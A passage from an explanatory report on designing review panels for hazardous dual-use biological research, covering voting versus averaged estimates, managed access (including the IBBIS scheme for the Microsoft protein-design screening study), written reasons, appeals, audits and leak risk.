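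Each new decision is another chance to release something hazardous by mistake. The panel of nine described earlier, which decides by majority, wrongly releases 2.0% of hazardous findings. If it votes again every year on the hazardous findings it blocked, and its errors are independent, it will have released 18% of them after ten renewals.

One solution is to make renewing a block easier than imposing it. If three objections out of nine are enough to renew a block, the panel releases only 0.3% of the blocked hazardous findings over ten years. A safe finding that the panel wrongly blocks then stays blocked for 1.4 years on average. In practice, both kinds of mistake will last longer if the same members keep reading the same file, so a renewal should require someone to look for new evidence.

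A block can be set to end when a specified event occurs, as well as on a fixed date. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting new pathogen data that could give AI models dangerous capabilities. The restrictions would be lifted for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing is then especially valuable. The paper also proposes guaranteeing researchers a time limit for decisions on how to classify their data.

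### Estimates instead of votes

Reviewers can estimate how large a risk is, and the institution can average their estimates. As shown earlier, averaging produces fewer errors than counting votes because it uses the strength of each opinion.

The median, or middle estimate, lacks this advantage. On a panel of five, the median is above the cut-off exactly when at least three estimates are, so the panel decides as it would by majority vote. A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. In the noisy-estimate model, five reviewers wrongly block a finding worth +1 about 3.1% of the time with the median, 1.8% with the trimmed mean and 1.3% with the ordinary mean.

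The ordinary mean is vulnerable to one extreme estimate. For example, a panel of five reviewers might block a finding if the combined chance of an attack is 1% or more. Four reviewers put the chance at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.5%. The table shows how much the combined estimate depends on the fifth.

| Way of combining the estimates | Fifth reviewer says 4% | Fifth reviewer says 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0% (blocked) | 8.2% (blocked) |
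| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Under the mean, the fifth reviewer can block the finding with any estimate of 3.9% or more, so a reviewer willing to exaggerate has a veto. The median stays at 0.3% whether the fifth reviewer says 4%, 40% or 100%. The geometric mean, which averages the odds on a logarithmic scale, gives the extreme estimate some influence, but much less than the mean does.

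The median's stability is a weakness when the extreme estimate is right. If an attack would kill 4,000 people, a 0.3% chance means 12 expected deaths and a 40% chance means 1,600. If the fifth reviewer is the only virologist on the panel, taking the median may discard the only estimate based on relevant knowledge.

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed during the Cold War, reduces this problem. Reviewers give their first estimates privately, read one another's reasons without names attached, and then estimate again. The virologist needs to persuade only two colleagues for the median to rise. If the argument convinces nobody, the panel can at least record that it heard the argument before setting the virologist's estimate aside.

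Diving competitions discard the highest and lowest marks to limit the influence of a biased judge. This method is harder to apply to hazardous findings because reviewers have rarely learned whether their past judgments of such risks were right. If their estimates vary as widely as those of the synthetic-biology experts, collecting them may be more useful for showing that reviewers disagree than for reaching a decision.

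### Partial release and managed access

Under managed access, the public version of a finding leaves out the hazardous details, and vetted users can apply to see them. Consider a finding whose full publication would do 100 units of good and 150 units of harm. A panel that can only publish in full or withhold should withhold it. But if vetted users would produce 80 of the 100 units of good, giving them access is better than withholding the finding as long as the controls prevent at least 47% of the harm.

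The redaction that the H5N1 board proposed in 2011 depended on such a system, but no agency was willing to run one. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere did find an organisation to run one for their October 2025 *Science* paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They had discovered that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that they often went unrecognised by the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to check orders. Because the flaw was in software, the team could follow the example of coordinated disclosure and keep it confidential until companies had installed patches.

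Fixing the screening systems took much less time than deciding what to publish. Bruce Wittmann, one of the paper's authors, said in a Microsoft Research podcast that the major systems had a patch within a week or two. The team then tested a wider range of proteins, improved the patches, and told the synthesis industry about the problem around July 2024. Deciding what to publish, and how, had no deadline and took a year and a half to nearly two years.

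The team received contradictory advice. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that a White House biosecurity official read the first paper at a 2023 workshop and told the team it probably did not want to distribute the paper. Some experts the team later consulted wanted full openness, and others wanted much more restraint. When the team submitted a version without the most sensitive details, the journal's peer reviewers asked for some of those details.

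The team and the journal settled on managed access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, a co-author, described three tiers of restricted material in the podcast. The first contains the redesigned protein sequences, the second adds whether the screening software caught each one, and the third contains the computer code. The team thought each tier would be more useful than the one before to someone who wanted to do harm.

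Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a system in which applicants for access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert biosecurity committee reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. The system also allows for declassification when the risk falls, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the system so that it can be maintained after the project ends.

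Alexanian said the committee starts from a presumption in favour of access and looks for grounds to rule an applicant out. It gives rejected applicants its reasons, and they can reply. The team also considered how much each detail would add to what a malicious person could already obtain, and therefore published a lot of information that the paper's December 2024 version had left out.

Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published figures on how many people have applied or gained access, or how long they waited. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues placed the supplementary data of a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, under the same system. Much the same team wrote both papers, so this second use is not evidence that other scientists find the system workable. The case does show that authors, a leading journal and an outside custodian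 can agree on terms.

A slow access committee can suppress a finding without refusing anyone. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers request internal data from large online platforms. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported in May that researchers had filed almost 50 requests since the process opened in October 2025, but none had yet obtained access. An official said the process was improving. Platform data are very different from hazardous findings, but an access scheme for biology could have the same problem. Its managers should publish their waiting times.

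Bloomfield and colleagues propose five levels of control, matched to the hazard of the data. The lowest level, which covers the vast majority of biological data, has no restrictions. For the most sensitive levels, they recommend trusted research environments, where approved users run their analyses on a secure system and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, including OpenSAFELY in England, but the systems are expensive and existing examples do not involve training large AI models. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, extend managed access from data to AI tools.

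### Written reasons and appeals

An institution can count an objection only if the reviewer gives reasons for it and says what evidence would remove the concern. This rule should eliminate many vague objections, but also a few sound ones that reviewers cannot put into words. If it eliminates half of a typical reviewer's false alarms and a tenth of their correct objections, the false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 10% and the hit rate from 80% to 72%.

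| Panel of five | Safe findings wrongly blocked | Hazardous findings wrongly released |
|---|---|---|
| Veto, no reasons required | 67% | 0.03% |
| Veto, reasons required | 41% | 0.2% |
| Majority, no reasons required | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Majority, reasons required | 0.9% | 13.8% |

At these rates, requiring reasons makes a veto much less damaging but more than doubles the share of hazardous findings that a majority panel releases. A majority panel should therefore either ask for reasons but still count the votes of reviewers who struggle to give them, or lower its blocking threshold.

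Written reasons also make appeals possible, because authors can't answer an objection they haven't seen. If the full reasons are too sensitive to share with the authors, the panel can tell them the general ground for its decision and give the details to the appeal panel.

The members of the appeal panel should have different training and sources of information from the original members. Suppose a panel wrongly blocks 20% of safe findings, and half of these mistakes come from an assumption common in its field. An appeal panel from the same field would repeat all of those mistakes and, if it is equally accurate otherwise, a fifth of the rest, leaving 12% of safe findings blocked. A panel that did not share the assumption would repeat only a fifth of all the mistakes, leaving 4% blocked.

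Appeals can increase the number of hazardous findings released, because authors appeal refusals but almost never appeal permission to publish. If two panels each independently misjudge 20% of hazardous findings and 20% of safe ones, and authors appeal every refusal, the share of hazardous findings released rises from 20% to 36%. If the appeal panel instead errs 2% of the time, the share rises only to 21.6%, and 0.4% of safe findings remain blocked. Institutions should therefore give appeals to their strongest panel and allow a further appeal only when there is new evidence.

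Research agencies have often made appeals difficult. Bloomfield and colleagues write that the NIH committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request. Scientists have complained that some of the committees' decisions seem arbitrary or obscure, and appealing them is difficult or impossible. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend allowing appeals to an independent body, and note that other American regulators, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, already allow appeals.

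### Audits of both kinds of decision

A two-sided audit takes random samples of blocked and released findings and gives them to new reviewers who do not know what the first panel decided. The random checks in the American policy of July 2026 cover only one of these two groups.

Suppose an institution has released 900 findings, 9 of them hazardous, and blocked 100, 60 of them safe. On average, an audit of 50 released findings would include 0.5 hazardous ones, and an audit of 50 blocked findings would include 30 safe ones. Even a small sample of blocked findings would show that the panel was too strict, unless the harm ratio was very high.

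Auditors also make mistakes, which matter most when the error they are looking for is rare. If they misjudge 2% of findings, they will wrongly call about one of the 50 released findings hazardous, so about two-thirds of the findings they flag in that sample will be safe. In the blocked sample, nearly all the findings they call safe will be safe.

Mistakes are easier to check in breast screening, because the Norwegian registry records later cancers in women whom radiologists dismissed as well as in those they recalled. A review panel's auditors can usually only compare their own judgment with the panel's. Including a few old cases with agreed answers would show how accurate the auditors are. If an audit shows that the institution wrongly blocked a finding, the institution can still release it, but after a wrongful release it can usually only prepare for the consequences and change its rules.

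### The risk of showing a finding to more people

Most of these designs reveal the hazardous details to more reviewers, any of whom might leak the information, lose a document or be hacked. The H5N1 review produced at least one leak, of a board member's letter of complaint rather than the experimental methods.

In the earlier example of two-stage review, 12 people read nearly every hazardous finding, compared with three under the veto. If each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, and a leak is as harmful as publication, a hazardous finding gets out 2.1% of the time under two-stage review and 1.1% under the veto. Counting leaks lowers the harm ratio above which the veto is better from about 5,000 to about 450. The objection is therefore serious for findings that could cause a pandemic. For most others, releasing nearly half of all safe findings that the veto would have blocked justifies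 an extra 1% chance that a hazardous finding gets out.

This calculation probably exaggerates the danger, since a leak to one person usually does less harm than publication in a journal. The authors, their colleagues and the journal's staff may also have already seen the details. Institutions can reduce the exposure by letting most of the second panel work from a summary while two or three specialists read the full text on a secure system. Averaging estimates and requiring written reasons need no extra readers, the original panel can handle renewals, and an audit exposes only the findings in its sample.

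Some checks can be done without anyone seeing the details. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes SecureDNA, a system that compares encrypted DNA orders with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences, so that customers' designs stay private and nobody can use the list as a guide. This works when the hazard is already on the list, but a panel judging whether a new finding is dangerous still needs people to read it.

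Managed access carries the largest risk of a leak because its purpose is to share the details. If each of 500 approved users has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 39%. Giving users copies of the data therefore suits findings for which an eventual leak would be tolerable, perhaps because a defence will exist by then. For more dangerous material, a trusted research environment is safer, since users never receive a copy, and the institution can keep the number of users small.
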